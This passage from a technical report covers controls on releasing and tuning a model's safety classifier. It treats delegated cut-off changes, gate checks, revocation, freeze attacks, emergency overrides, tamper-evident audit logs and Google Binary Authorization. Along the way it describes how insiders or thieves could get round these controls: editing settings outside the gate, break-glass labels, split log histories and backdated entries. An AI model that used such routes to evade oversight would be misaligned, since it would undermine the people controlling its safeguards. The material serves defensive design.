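Most of these fields have counterparts in recent designs for AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a well-scoped delegation constrains: resources, operations, their arguments, time, purpose and onward delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes delegations that hold only under a condition, such as the region being the EU. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each signed record also contains the hash of the record it derives from, so nobody can attach it to a different chain.

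*AgentCap* (2026) gives an exact rule for onward delegation. A delegated permission must keep the same action and resource as its parent. It may not allow more uses or expire later, and its remaining depth, the number of further delegations it permits, must be strictly smaller:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the budget of uses, e the expiry and d the depth. The engineer's record has d = 0, and depth cannot be negative, so no valid record can derive from it.

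The limit of 20 changes matters more if the delegate is a program. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) shows that the number of unauthorised operations under a time limit can grow with the product of the delegate's speed and the length of the delegation. A program that made one change per second could make 259,200 in 72 hours, but the record allows only 20. In simulations, compared with time limits, limits on the number of operations reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120 in one scenario and 184 in another. However, a single bad change to a cut-off can do most of the damage, so the range protects version 7 better than the limit of 20 changes does.

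Naming a person also establishes who is responsible for the change. Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding* that human colleagues are responsible by default, through contracts and professional duties, while nobody is responsible for an AI agent's approval unless the organisation arranges it. If the developer gave this delegation to an agent, the developer would also have to name an accountable person.

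For the delegation to work, the live cut-off must be in a separate signed settings file outside version 7's manifest. Otherwise each adjustment would change the manifest's digest, and the delegation would no longer match the model. The deployment order must also name both the stricter approval and the delegation. The engineer can then adjust the cut-off alone within the range, which saves time, but anyone who takes over the engineer's login can do the same.

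### How the gate checks a request

When the engineer submits a signed request to change the cut-off, the release gate goes through these steps and refuses the request at the first failure.

1. Read the time from a trusted clock and load the safety team's latest list of revoked delegations. Refuse if the list is out of date.
2. Verify the safety role's signatures on the delegation record, counting each key once, and check that the deployment order names the record.
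3. Check that the time falls between the record's two dates and that the record is not on the revoked list.
4. Verify the signature on the request and check that it belongs to the engineer's login. Refuse any other signer, since the record allows no onward delegation.
5. Compare the digest of the model on the server, and the server's region, with the record. The gate has to establish both itself, because the request could contain false values.
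6. Check that the request changes only the cut-off, that the new value is in the range, and that the engineer has made fewer than 20 changes.
7. Apply the change, confirming in the same operation that the delegation is still in force.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00, set version 7 in Europe to 0.70 | Accepted | Every check succeeds |
| Tuesday 16:00, set version 7 in Europe to 0.78 | Refused at step 6 | The limit is 0.75, although the team once approved 0.80 |
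| Wednesday 11:00, set version 7.1 in Europe to 0.70 | Refused at step 5 | The model has a different digest |
| Thursday 09:05, set version 7 in Europe to 0.65 | Refused at step 3 | The delegation ended five minutes earlier |

The safety team tested the range on version 7, so the request for version 7.1 is refused even if the new version only fixes a small fault. A different model may give more dangerous answers to the requests that get past the classifier at 0.70.

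A single delegation must authorise every part of a change. Suppose the safety team issues a second record that lets the engineer set version 7.1 between 0.60 and 0.65. A gate that checks the version and the setting separately could match version 7.1 to this record and 0.75 to another live record, and so accept a setting that nobody approved for that version. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this evidence pooling and requires the checker to find a single complete justification for the exact change.

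Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 security advisories from three AI agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the software carried out an action that the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, the software still accepted an approval after the facts behind it had changed, for example because a script had been rewritten or a policy tightened. The sample is too small to show how common either fault is, but it suggests that developers should worry about the scope of an approval at least as much as its expiry.

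Step 7 repeats an earlier check because the facts can change while the gate is working. TUF instead records the time when an update begins and uses it for every expiry check, so that a file cannot expire halfway through. This is convenient for an updater, but under this approach a delegation could end while a server spent 20 minutes loading a model, and the change would still go through. Santos-Grueiro's design checks authority in the same operation that makes the change permanent. If one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, the first can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation.

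### Freeze attacks and the gate's clock

Samuel and colleagues distinguish implicit revocation, which happens automatically at a set date or after a set number of uses, from explicit revocation, in which the delegating role signs a notice. Explicit revocation can take effect sooner, but only once the notice has been delivered.

Suppose the safety team learns at 19:00 on Monday that someone has stolen the engineer's login, and signs a revocation. An intruder who controls the network connection to the European data centre cannot forge a signature, but can withhold the revocation and keep sending the old list of revoked delegations, which is called a freeze attack. If the old list never expires, the thief can use the delegation for the remaining 62 hours.

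Short expiry dates limit the delay. Signing could be split as it is in TUF, with the safety team signing the list once a day and an automated key signing a notice every 15 minutes that identifies the latest list. The gate would refuse delegated changes once the notice was more than 15 minutes old. A thief who also had the automated key could sign fresh notices for the old list, but only until that list expired a day later. However, an ordinary network failure of more than 15 minutes would also stop the engineer from making legitimate changes.

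All of this depends on the gate's clock being right. If an intruder sets it back from Friday to Wednesday, the expired delegation looks valid again. Samuel and colleagues warn that systems which get the time from an insecure server may fail to detect expired files for this reason. Their 2010 design also puts a creation time in each signed file, which gives the gate some protection, because a notice dated later than the gate's clock shows that the clock is behind. But an intruder who also withholds new notices can avoid this check. The gate therefore needs an authenticated source of time that the server's ordinary administrators cannot change.

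The Update Framework leaves open whether updaters need a special mode for the many users whose computer clocks are wrong. A release gate should not have this mode, because it would make every expiry date optional. Expiry dates also work only if the checking program enforces them. In a 2023 intrusion, Microsoft's services accepted signatures from an expired key.

### When a change outlasts the authority behind it

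The certificate, the delegation and the change each have their own lifetime. In the example, the engineer logs in on Tuesday and receives a signing certificate that lasts ten minutes. The delegation lasts until Thursday at 09:00. The new cut-off of 0.70 lasts until something changes it.

The request that the engineer signed at 14:00 remains valid after the certificate expires if a trusted record, such as a dated entry in a transparency log, shows it was signed before then. The delegation also continues, and the engineer can log in again for a new certificate. The delegation record names a login because short-lived certificates usually come with a new key each time. A record that named one key would stop working after ten minutes.

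The end of the delegation at 09:00 on Thursday does not restore the old cut-off, because a gate that acts only on requests does nothing when no request arrives. Version 7 could therefore keep running at 0.70 for months after the authority to set that value had expired, even though every signature in the log was genuine.

To prevent this, the developer can give each change an end time and have the server confirm regularly that the setting is still authorised. The simplest rule is to end each change when the delegation ends, or earlier if the engineer asked for less time. If every change instead lasted 24 hours from its own start, a change made at 08:59 on Thursday, just before a 72-hour delegation expired, would run until 08:59 on Friday, almost 96 hours after the safety team granted the delegation.

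The server must then either return to the last approved state, which for version 7 in Europe is a cut-off of 0.60, or stop the service. Returning to the approved state is the better default because it keeps the service running in a form that the safety team has reviewed. The server must stop the service if the approved state is itself the problem, for instance because the team has found a backdoor in the weights, or if the approval for that state has also expired.

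Stopping prevents further harm from the model's answers, but it cuts off people who depend on the service and lets an attacker take the model offline by blocking the confirmation messages. Neither choice repairs what happened while the change was in force. If the server keeps the classifier's scores, however, staff can look up every request that scored between 0.60 and 0.70 and read the answers that got through only because of the change.

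### Authority that lapses when the facts change

A delegation may stop making sense before it expires. On Tuesday evening, somebody might publish a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets them past a model's restraints. The test report behind the range of 0.60 to 0.75 would still be genuine and recent, but it would cover only older attacks.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between valid and applicable evidence. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and still in date, and applicable if present conditions match the assumptions under which it was collected. It must be both to support an agent's authority. When the evidence no longer supports the agent's current level of authority, the policy sets a lower level, and the system increases a counter that Shajari calls the authority epoch. Each approved action carries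 the number of the epoch in which it was approved, and an enforcement program refuses actions with an old number.

Shajari built a prototype for an AI trading agent with a simulated stockbroker and reported six cases. The table's last column adds counterparts for version 7, which nobody has tested.

| Case | What changed | Result in the trading prototype | Counterpart for version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
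| S1 | The agent requested an action outside its permitted list | Refused before it reached the broker | The engineer tries to edit the system prompt |
| S2 | A different model replaced the tested one | The agent's authority shrank | Version 7.1 replaces version 7 |
| S4-U | The market entered conditions that the tests had not covered, then returned to normal | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading ended; the authority returned with normal conditions | A new jailbreak appears, and the team later tests against it |
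| S7 | Two policies met the same change | One cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading; the other set $5,000 and let it continue | Two developers choose different fallback settings |
| S9 | Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing, and earlier approvals still worked | Someone redesigns the monitoring screen |
| S10 | Authority shrank after an order had received approval | Refused, and the broker received no call | A request for 0.75 is waiting when the team reduces the range |

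Case S4-U is the most useful for model releases, because the agent, its credentials and the age of its evidence all stayed the same. A check of the model's digest would have found nothing wrong. The response was also gradual, since the agent could still analyse shares and propose small orders for a human to approve, much as version 7 could fall back to 0.60 without going offline.

Shajari acknowledges that the tests are limited. They cover one domain, and the experimenter supplied the change in market conditions. They therefore show that the program responds correctly when told that its evidence no longer applies, but not that it would detect this itself. A computer can measure market volatility every second, whereas a developer may not hear of a new jailbreak for weeks. The S10 test presented the old order directly to a local gateway and did not examine whether authority could change between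 the check and the broker's acceptance.

Zhang and Zhang reach a similar result by listing in each grant the kinds of change that leave it in force, such as a small update to the agent's memory. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. A separate fixed limit, B, restricts what the agent can do while the grant is in force. If the software proposes permissions P, the agent receives only P ∩ B, the part of P within B. In the engineer's case, a proposed range of 0.60 to 0.80 would become 0.60 to 0.75. The proof assumes that every action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot alter. The preprint's classification of changes is a checklist, not a tested detector.

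For a developer, the practical measure is how long authority continues after the reason for it has gone. Dykstra calls this invalidation latency and proposes it as one of two measures for testing such mechanisms. A safety team could measure it in a drill by announcing a fictitious jailbreak and timing how long the gate continued to accept 0.75.

### Renewals that become permanent

If the attacks are not over on Thursday morning, the simplest course is to sign the same delegation for another 72 hours. A team that did this all year would sign about 122 delegations, and would probably stop reading them after the first few. The temporary range would then have become the normal configuration without the review one usually receives.

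Limiting a delegation's total time, including renewals, works better than making each delegation shorter, which would require more frequent approvals. Zhang and Zhang note that repeated requests for confirmation cause consent fatigue, in which people approve out of habit. The safety team could allow two renewals, for nine days in all, after which it must either review 0.75 as a regular setting or let the delegation end. The gate can enforce the limit only if each renewal names the original record, since otherwise the engineer could request a "new" delegation with the same contents.

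The reason for renewing a delegation also matters, because an engineer who wants an extension will naturally report that nothing went wrong in the last 72 hours. Zhang and Zhang discuss a related problem with agents whose good record comes from the same session that benefits from it. Such a record may be informative, but the agent partly controls it, so they suggest adding an outside check, such as an independent evaluator or a fresh human signature. For version 7, someone outside the on-call team could test the current setting against the week's attacks before the safety team signs again.

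### Emergency overrides

Some emergencies fall outside any delegation that a team would sign in advance. For example, if a faulty classifier scores calls for medical help at 0.85, the engineer's limit of 0.75 is too low to let them through.

An emergency override is a recorded procedure for acting without the usual signatures when waiting for them would do more harm. In Zhang and Zhang's model, evidence gathered after a grant cannot raise its fixed limit, and only a new grant can replace that limit. An override that followed this rule would be a new grant, signed by people the safety team had named in advance. For version 7, two managers on duty from different departments could jointly allow a cut-off of up to 0.90 for four hours. The gate would immediately alert the whole safety team, keep all monitoring on, and return to the approved setting after four hours unless the team signed something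 else first.

The override needs strong protection because it bypasses every other signature. If one manager could invoke it alone, a thief would need only that manager's key, even if ordinary safety approvals required several. The developer should also permit only a few emergency actions. These should not include using an untested adapter, which an emergency is unlikely to require, or turning off monitoring, which an intruder would want more than any legitimate user would.

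The developer can often avoid loosening any safeguards. If version 7 showed a fixed message with emergency telephone numbers whenever the classifier blocked a medical request, a classifier fault would do less harm and the managers could more easily wait for the safety team. The safety team can test and approve such a message months before anyone needs it.

### One person to stop, two to loosen

A developer may reasonably let one person stop a model but require two to loosen its restraints. Both rules protect against a single mistaken or dishonest employee. They differ because a mistaken stop interrupts the service only until someone restarts it, while a mistaken loosening can produce answers that nobody can take back.

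Delay also does more harm when someone needs to stop the model. If stopping it required two people, each available 98% of the time, there would be about 14 days a year in total when nobody could stop it. If any one of five people could stop it, at least one would almost always be available.

Letting any one of five people stop the model makes sabotage easier. If each key has the same invented 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief could shut the model down that year is about 9.6%. The chance that a thief could loosen its restrictions, which takes two stolen keys, is 0.04%. A developer might accept this risk for a chatbot, but stopping a service that hospitals use during operations can itself be dangerous. For such a service, perhaps a single person should only be able to return the model to its strictest approved setting.

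Restarting a stopped model should require more than the key that stopped it. Otherwise, someone who stole that key could stop the model and restart it as an older, weaker version. If the safety approval is still valid, a new deployment order for exactly the same configuration is enough. If the person who stopped the model suspected a fault in its behaviour, the safety team should sign again first, because its earlier approval did not take that fault into account.

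## Audit logs: what they record and what they can prove

After the engineer's 72 hours end, the safety team may want to know what the engineer changed, which authority allowed it, and whether the old cut-off was restored. The team can answer these questions from an audit log only if the gate recorded the facts at the time and nobody could change them later without detection.

### What an entry contains

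The engineer's signed request shows which cut-off the engineer asked for, but not whether the gate approved it or which policy the gate applied. The table lists fields that supply this missing information, with the values for Tuesday's change to 0.70. It combines requirements from several designs for software and AI agents and is not a published standard.

| Field | Value for Tuesday's change |
|---|---|
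| Type of event | Change under a delegation |
| Who acted | The on-call engineer's login |
| Role and key | Delegate of the safety role; the key in the engineer's ten-minute certificate |
| What the person signed | The digests of the request and of version 7's manifest |
| Authority | The digest of Monday's delegation record |
| Policy version | The digest of the gate's policy at 14:00 |
| Evidence relied on | The digest of the test report for cut-offs from 0.60 to 0.75 |
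| Reason | Attacks have eased and the classifier is blocking harmless requests |
| Start | Tuesday 14:00 |
| Expiry | Thursday 09:00 |
| Result | Accepted |
| What happened at expiry | A later entry, which names this one |

The policy field follows a rule in the architecture of SCITT, the IETF group on supply-chain transparency. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes a service that checks signed statements, adds them to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The service must log its admission policy and give auditors enough information to repeat each check under the policy in force at the time. Without the policy field, an auditor in June could see that the gate accepted 0.70 in March, but not whether somebody had loosened the rules for an hour.

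The same document, a proposed internet standard, lists release approvals and deployment records among the statements people might log. Under the proposal, signers should avoid using a key for more than one purpose, but they may use one key for all their statements, so a separate key for safety approval is not required.

The entry names the engineer because the safety team did not make the change. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) warns that the actions of AI agents often can't be distinguished from those of the users they represent, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. South wants delegates to remain identifiable and suggests that logs tie each login to the specific authority it used.

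The gate has to write a new entry at expiry, because nobody can fill in the last field on Tuesday and editing the entry on Thursday is not allowed. If the new entry is missing, staff should check whether the cut-off is still 0.70.

The whole delegation would leave eight entries.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event | Signed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 08:30 | Approval of version 7 in Europe at 0.60 | Two safety keys | Recorded |
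| 2 | Monday 08:40 | Delegation to the engineer, 0.60 to 0.75, for 72 hours from 09:00 | Two safety keys | Recorded |
| 3 | Monday 08:50 | Order to serve version 7 in Europe, naming the approval and the delegation | Deployment key | Accepted; cut-off set to 0.60 |
| 4 | Tuesday 14:00 | Request for 0.70 | Engineer | Accepted until Thursday 09:00 |
| 5 | Tuesday 16:00 | Request for 0.78 | Engineer | Refused: above 0.75 |
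| 6 | Wednesday 11:00 | Request for 0.70 on version 7.1 | Engineer | Refused: different model |
| 7 | Thursday 09:00 | Expiry of the delegation | The gate's own key | Cut-off returned to 0.60 |
| 8 | Thursday 09:05 | Request for 0.65 | Engineer | Refused: delegation over |

Three of the eight are refusals, which a log of successful changes would leave out. The request for 0.78 may mean only that the range was too narrow, but somebody with the engineer's login could also have been testing the limit.

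An emergency override needs the same fields, plus the names of the people the gate alerted. A revocation entry should record when the safety team signed the notice and when the gate received it, because a thief could still use the delegation between those times.

### Hash chains

In an ordinary database, an administrator could change the 0.75 in entry 2 to 0.90 and leave no trace. A hash chain makes such an edit visible by including the hash of each entry in the next one. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, uses one in software that makes decisions such as whether a health insurer should pay for a treatment. If cᵢ is the content of entry i in a fixed format, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, then

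hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two strings. Changing entry 2 changes h₂, and therefore every hash up to h₈. Seck's software can recompute the chain and report the first broken link. It also logs its choice of each next step before taking that step. A release gate could likewise log a decision to loosen a setting before acting on it, so that a crash would leave an entry without a change and not a change without an entry.

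An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can recompute the hashes h₂ to h₈, and the altered chain will then pass every check. The edit can be detected only if someone outside the administrator's control kept a copy of the old h₈. Seck's benchmark of 11 cases measured the quality of the decisions and did not test whether the log could resist such an attack.

A chain is also awkward for an auditor who needs to check one entry. To connect entry 2 to h₈, the auditor needs the contents of all the later entries, which may be numerous or confidential.

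### A Merkle tree with four entries

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs, so that a short proof is enough for any entry. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Let e₁ to e₄ be the first four entries in the example, and H the hash function. The log first hashes each entry:

a = H(0 ‖ e₁), b = H(0 ‖ e₂), c = H(0 ‖ e₃), d = H(0 ‖ e₄).

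It then hashes the results in pairs, and the pairs together:

p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), q = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d), R₄ = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q).

The bytes 0 and 1 label entries and pairs respectively. Without these labels, someone could pass off the joined string a ‖ b as an entry. The last hash, R₄, is the root, and it depends on all four entries. The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and the result is called a checkpoint.

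An inclusion proof lets an auditor who holds R₄ confirm that the delegation, e₂, is in the log. The operator supplies e₂ and two hashes, a and q. The auditor computes b from e₂, then p from a and b, and then H(1 ‖ p ‖ q). If the result equals R₄, the log contains the delegation. The auditor learns nothing about the other three entries except the two hashes.

A consistency proof shows that an old log is a prefix of the new one, meaning that the operator has only added entries. On Monday the log had three entries. The third had no partner, so the root was R₃ = H(1 ‖ p ‖ c). On Tuesday the operator adds e₄ and sends the auditor p, c and d. The auditor makes two comparisons:

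H(1 ‖ p ‖ c) must equal R₃, and H(1 ‖ p ‖ H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)) must equal R₄.

The same p and c appear in both equations, so the first three entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered the range in e₂ overnight, p would be different, and the operator could satisfy both equations only by finding a hash collision.

The proofs stay short as the log grows. With a million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes (640 bytes with SHA-256) and a consistency proof at most 21.

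### Different histories for different readers

Both proofs check the log against a root that the auditor already holds, but they do not show that everyone else holds the same root. Suppose the gate accepts only approvals that appear in the log, and an intruder controls the log server and has stolen enough keys to approve a failed candidate. The intruder shows the gate a history in which entry 5 is the forged approval, and shows the safety team another in which entry 5 is the refused request for 0.78. Both histories extend the same four entries, so each passes its consistency check, and the safety team never sees the forgery.

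Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their protocol treats each log as a trusted third party and leaves the remedy to other mechanisms. The usual remedy is a witness, an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if the checkpoint extends the last one the witness signed. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies how logs and witnesses communicate.

1. The log operator sends the new checkpoint, the size of the last one that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
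2. The witness verifies the log's signature and compares the old size with its own record. It refuses if they differ.
3. The witness checks the consistency proof. If both checkpoints have the same size, their roots must be identical.
4. The witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the time, called a cosignature.

The witness must compare and save in a single operation, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could make it go back to a shorter log. A witness that has signed the gate's five-entry history will reject the safety team's version, and it may keep the conflicting request as evidence against the operator.

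One witness is not enough if different readers rely on different witnesses. A cosignature shows only that nobody has presented a split history to the witness that issued it, according to a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project. Readers can therefore require cosignatures from several witnesses, as *tlog cosignature* suggests.

The number needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose readers require t of n witnesses, and f witnesses are dishonest. Each honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting histories, and each dishonest witness can sign both. The two histories can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f cosignatures between them, but they need 2t. A split is impossible if

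2t > n + f.

If a checkpoint needs signatures from two of three witnesses, one dishonest witness makes a split possible. Two conflicting checkpoints need four signatures in total, and three witnesses can supply four if one of them signs both. Requiring four of five protects against two dishonest witnesses, because two conflicting checkpoints would then need eight signatures and the witnesses could supply only seven. However, the log can't issue an accepted checkpoint while two of the five witnesses are offline.

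A log server might also show the safety team an old but genuine history. The witness protocol does not solve this problem, and according to its text, a mechanism for monitors is still under discussion. Meanwhile, the team could reject any checkpoint whose cosignatures are more than, say, an hour old.

### Sigstore's log for signed models

Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records each model's signature and short-lived certificate. The developer stores the inclusion proof with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. Sigstore presents the log as a defence against an insider who releases a model in the company's name.

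*Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) stresses that the log makes an insider's release visible to anyone who looks. The log does not block the release, and an attacker with a stolen login can get a valid entry. Trail of Bits has therefore worked on rekor-monitor, which checks the log's consistency and notifies signers when somebody uses their identity. Sigstore's *Threat Model* likewise tells users to do both checks and to protect their login accounts with a second factor.

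For version 7, the safety team would compare every log entry under its members' logins with its own list of reviews. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* gives an example of a monitoring job that runs every hour. On that schedule, if a thief signed an approval at 02:10, the alert would arrive at about 03:00. The gate might already have loaded the model by then, so it could hold each new approval for two hours to give the team time to object. The alert should also go to several people, since a thief who has one reviewer's login may be able to delete that reviewer's email.

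According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the version of Rekor released in late 2025 accepts only two kinds of entry, one for signed artefacts and one for signed attestations, and does not store the attestations themselves. A developer who logged a safety approval there would have to keep the text elsewhere. The new version also has no search index, so a signer needs a monitor that reads new entries. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that its AICR project sends attestations to this version by default.

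Sigstore promised at the launch that witnessing would follow soon, and its release notes for 10 November 2025 list witnessing as enabled in the software. This shows that an operator can use witnesses, but not that independent parties were watching the public log.

### False statements and missing entries

A witnessed log gives an auditor good evidence that the holder of a key signed a statement, that the statement was in the log by a certain time, and that nobody has since removed or moved it. Entries appear in the order the log received them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that people may have signed them in a different order, unless the log's policy rules this out.

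The dates inside entries may also be false. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) puts the limit on backdating an entry at the interval between checkpoints plus the time a witness takes to respond. Suppose the developer issues a checkpoint at half past every hour. An engineer with access to the log could sign a change at 09:05 on Thursday and date it 08:55, five minutes before the delegation ended. Both times fall between the 08:30 and 09:30 checkpoints, so nobody could detect the false date from the log. A checkpoint at 09:00 would make it detectable.

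An auditor can use the log to see which test report the safety team relied on and who signed it. This helps find the cause if the report was forged, but neither a log nor a signature can show that a statement is true.

Omissions are harder to find. A signer may log some statements and withhold others, so Birkholz and colleagues advise users to reject statements without a receipt from a log they trust. A gate that enforces this rule will not serve a model based on an unlogged approval. But an administrator who edits the cut-off directly on the server bypasses the gate and leaves no log entry. To catch this, an independent program would have to read the live settings regularly and compare them with the log. If the server had a cut-off of 0.95 while the last entry gave 0.60, the model would be running without approval even though the log was intact.

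Mih concedes that the design can't rule out a developer keeping a second log for awkward decisions. It can show only that nobody has removed anything from the log the witnesses know about.

### Who runs, reads and keeps the log

If the engineers who release models also run the log, they can delay entries or leave them out. It would be better run by a security team that holds none of the four signing keys, with witnesses outside the company. A public log such as Rekor gives more independence, and Sigstore allows signers to post to several logs at once, but the developer then depends on an outside service. Sigstore states a 99.5% availability target for the original Rekor, which permits about 44 hours of downtime a year. A gate could reasonably wait for the log before loosening a restraint, but it should not wait before stopping the model, and can store that entry locally until the log returns.

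Attackers can also learn from public entries. Anyone who read entry 2 on Monday would know that the European classifier might become more permissive that week. Birkholz and colleagues note that even a log that holds only hashes can reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its files.

As a compromise, Mih's draft proposes that the developer keep the log private and send only checkpoints to independent witnesses, who learn how many entries there are and how often the developer issues checkpoints. The developer must announce a maximum interval between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable. A witness that the developer runs counts only as a copy. The draft is an individual submission from August 2026 and has no formal standing, but its arrangement suits a laboratory with confidential safety records. The safety team and the log's operators could read everything,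 an outside auditor could read entries under a confidentiality agreement, and the public could see the checkpoints.

The witnesses cannot replace a lost entry, because they never received it. The developer therefore needs to keep backups of the entries, the evidence and the old public keys for at least as long as anyone uses the model or a model derived from it, and longer if the law requires it. Users of Rekor have a similar duty, because Sigstore periodically replaces each log with a new one and freezes the old one. Sigstore advises them to save inclusion proofs with their files. Mih thinks witnesses should also keep every checkpoint, although the witness protocol requires them to store only the latest.

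### Committing to confidential test results

The report supporting a safety approval may describe how version 7 responds to questions about weapons, and publishing it could help attackers. Birkholz and colleagues allow a signer to sign the hash of a sensitive document and keep the document private. An auditor who later receives the document can hash it and compare the result with the signed hash.

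A plain hash can give away a short or predictable result. If the document says only that version 7 answered some number of 1,000 dangerous requests, an outsider can hash all 1,001 possible versions in less than a second and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number r of 256 bits before hashing the message m:

C = SHA-256(r ‖ m).

The developer logs a commitment C, which is a hash of the result m and a secret random value r. Without r, nobody can test guesses about m. To open the commitment, the developer gives r and m to the auditor, who recomputes C and compares it with the log. The developer cannot substitute a better result at that point, because this would require a hash collision.

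The developer could still log three commitments with different results and later open the most favourable one. The safety approval must therefore name the commitment the reviewers relied on, and the auditor should ask about any others logged for version 7. If each test has its own r and commitment, the developer can show the auditor the results on cyber attacks without disclosing those on biological weapons.

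The auditor learns from this that the reviewers had the same results, but has to repeat the tests to find out whether the results were right. The developer also has to keep r as carefully as the results, because nobody can open the commitment without it.

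## Deployed systems that separate signing authority

Several companies already run software that blocks a program from starting until the right parties have signed it. None of this software includes a safety key for an AI model, but some of it divides powers much as version 7's four keys do. The important details in each case are which powers are separate, who holds the keys, what the checking program requires and how somebody could bypass it.

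### Google's Binary Authorization

Binary Authorization is a Google Cloud service that checks container images, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. When someone asks a cluster (a group of servers managed together) to start an image, the service checks for the signatures that the customer's policy requires and can refuse the request.

In Google Cloud's terms, a signer is a person or automated process that signs an image's digest with a private key. An attestor is a record that holds the public key for checking those signatures; it does not sign anything. The policy lists one attestor for each person or process that must approve an image.

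Customers can spread these parts over separate projects, Google Cloud's units of access control, so that different staff administer them. In Google Cloud's guide *Configure a multi-project setup*, one project holds the clusters and the policy that governs them, another holds the attestors and a third holds the signed attestations.

In Google Cloud's table of typical duties, the security operations team both creates attestors and edits the policy. This team often manages the private keys as well. An intruder with one of this team's accounts could replace all of version 7's public keys or remove the signature requirement. But the permissions are separate, so a developer can assign policy editing to other people.

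Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.binaryauthorization.v1* specifies that an image passes only if every attestor on the list has a valid attestation, but an attestor with several public keys accepts a signature from any one of them. A deputy whose key is added to the safety attestor could therefore give safety approval alone.

The format has no setting that requires two of three keys, but a developer could probably get the same effect with several attestors. Suppose the safety team holds keys a, b and c, and the policy lists three attestors that accept a signature from either key in {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} respectively. One signer can satisfy two of these attestors, while any two signers can satisfy all three. A threshold of t of n keys needs one attestor for every group of n − t + 1 keys, so three of five would take ten attestors. This workaround is an inference from the rule and would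 need testing before use.

A more serious limit is how little the signed text contains. In Google Cloud's tutorial, it has the image's path, its digest and a fixed label, whichever attestor it is for, so a signature's meaning depends entirely on whose key made it. A safety signature in this format can't include a cut-off of 0.80, a reference to a test report or an expiry date. The developer would have to store the cut-off inside the image, so that changing it changes the digest. The weights would have to be stored there too. If the container downloads them after it starts, Binary Authorization has checked only the program that loads them.

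### A four-attestor policy for version 7

The following policy uses the format in Google Cloud's *Policy YAML reference*. The project and cluster names are invented.

```yaml
name: projects/model-serving/policy
globalPolicyEvaluationMode: ENABLE
defaultAdmissionRule:
  evaluationMode: ALWAYS_DENY
  enforcementMode: ENFORCED_BLOCK_AND_AUDIT_LOG
clusterAdmissionRules:
  europe-west1-b.europe-cluster:
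    evaluationMode: REQUIRE_ATTESTATION
    enforcementMode: ENFORCED_BLOCK_AND_AUDIT_LOG
    requireAttestationsBy:
    - projects/artefact-team/attestors/artefact
    - projects/provenance-team/attestors/provenance
    - projects/safety-team/attestors/safety
    - projects/deployment-team/attestors/deploy-europe
```

The second line lets the cluster run the system images that Google maintains. The default rule blocks all other images, except in the European cluster, where that cluster's own rule applies instead. The signed text cannot name a data centre, so the policy has to. The deploy-europe key authorises service in Europe only because its attestor appears in the European cluster's rule.

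Google's tutorial keeps all attestors in one project. Here each team's attestor is in a separate project, so no attestor administrator can replace all four public keys. The results in the table follow from Google Cloud's documentation, not from a test of this policy.

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start version 7 in Europe with all four signatures | Runs | Every listed attestor has a valid signature |
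| Start a candidate that failed its safety review | Blocked and logged | The safety signature is missing |
| Start version 7 in another cluster of the project | Blocked and logged | The default rule refuses it |
| Change the cut-off to 0.95 inside the image | Blocked and logged | The new image has a new digest and no signatures |
| Change the cut-off in a control panel outside the image | Takes effect | The service checks only the image |
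| Start the failed candidate with an emergency label | Runs and logged | The label overrides the policy |
| Withdraw the safety signature while version 7 is running | Keeps running | Enforcement happens only at the start |

### Exemptions, emergencies and running containers

A policy editor can also switch a rule from blocking to dry run, in which case the service logs images that break the rule but lets them start. Google Cloud offers this mode for testing a policy before enforcing it and reports that most production rules block. A project without any policy admits every image. Staff also have to enable the check for each cluster, so a cluster administrator who leaves it off can deploy images without any signatures.

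Exempt images always start. The default list covers folders of images that Google's cluster software needs, and customers can add folders with a wildcard. If the version 7 developer exempted a folder of monitoring tools, anyone who could upload to that folder could run an unapproved model from it. Exempting a single digest is much safer because it admits only that exact image.

In an emergency, an engineer can add a "break-glass" label to the request, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. The image then starts even if it doesn't meet the policy. The service logs every use of the label, even when the image would have passed without it, and the customer can set the log to trigger an alert. Google also asks for a written justification on Cloud Run, another of its services for running containers.

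The label gives much broader power than the two-manager override suggested for version 7, because it needs no second signature, admits any image and has no time limit. Unless the developer adds a rule about who may use it, anyone who can start containers can bypass all four keys. A thief with the login of someone who can start containers could do so too, although not secretly.

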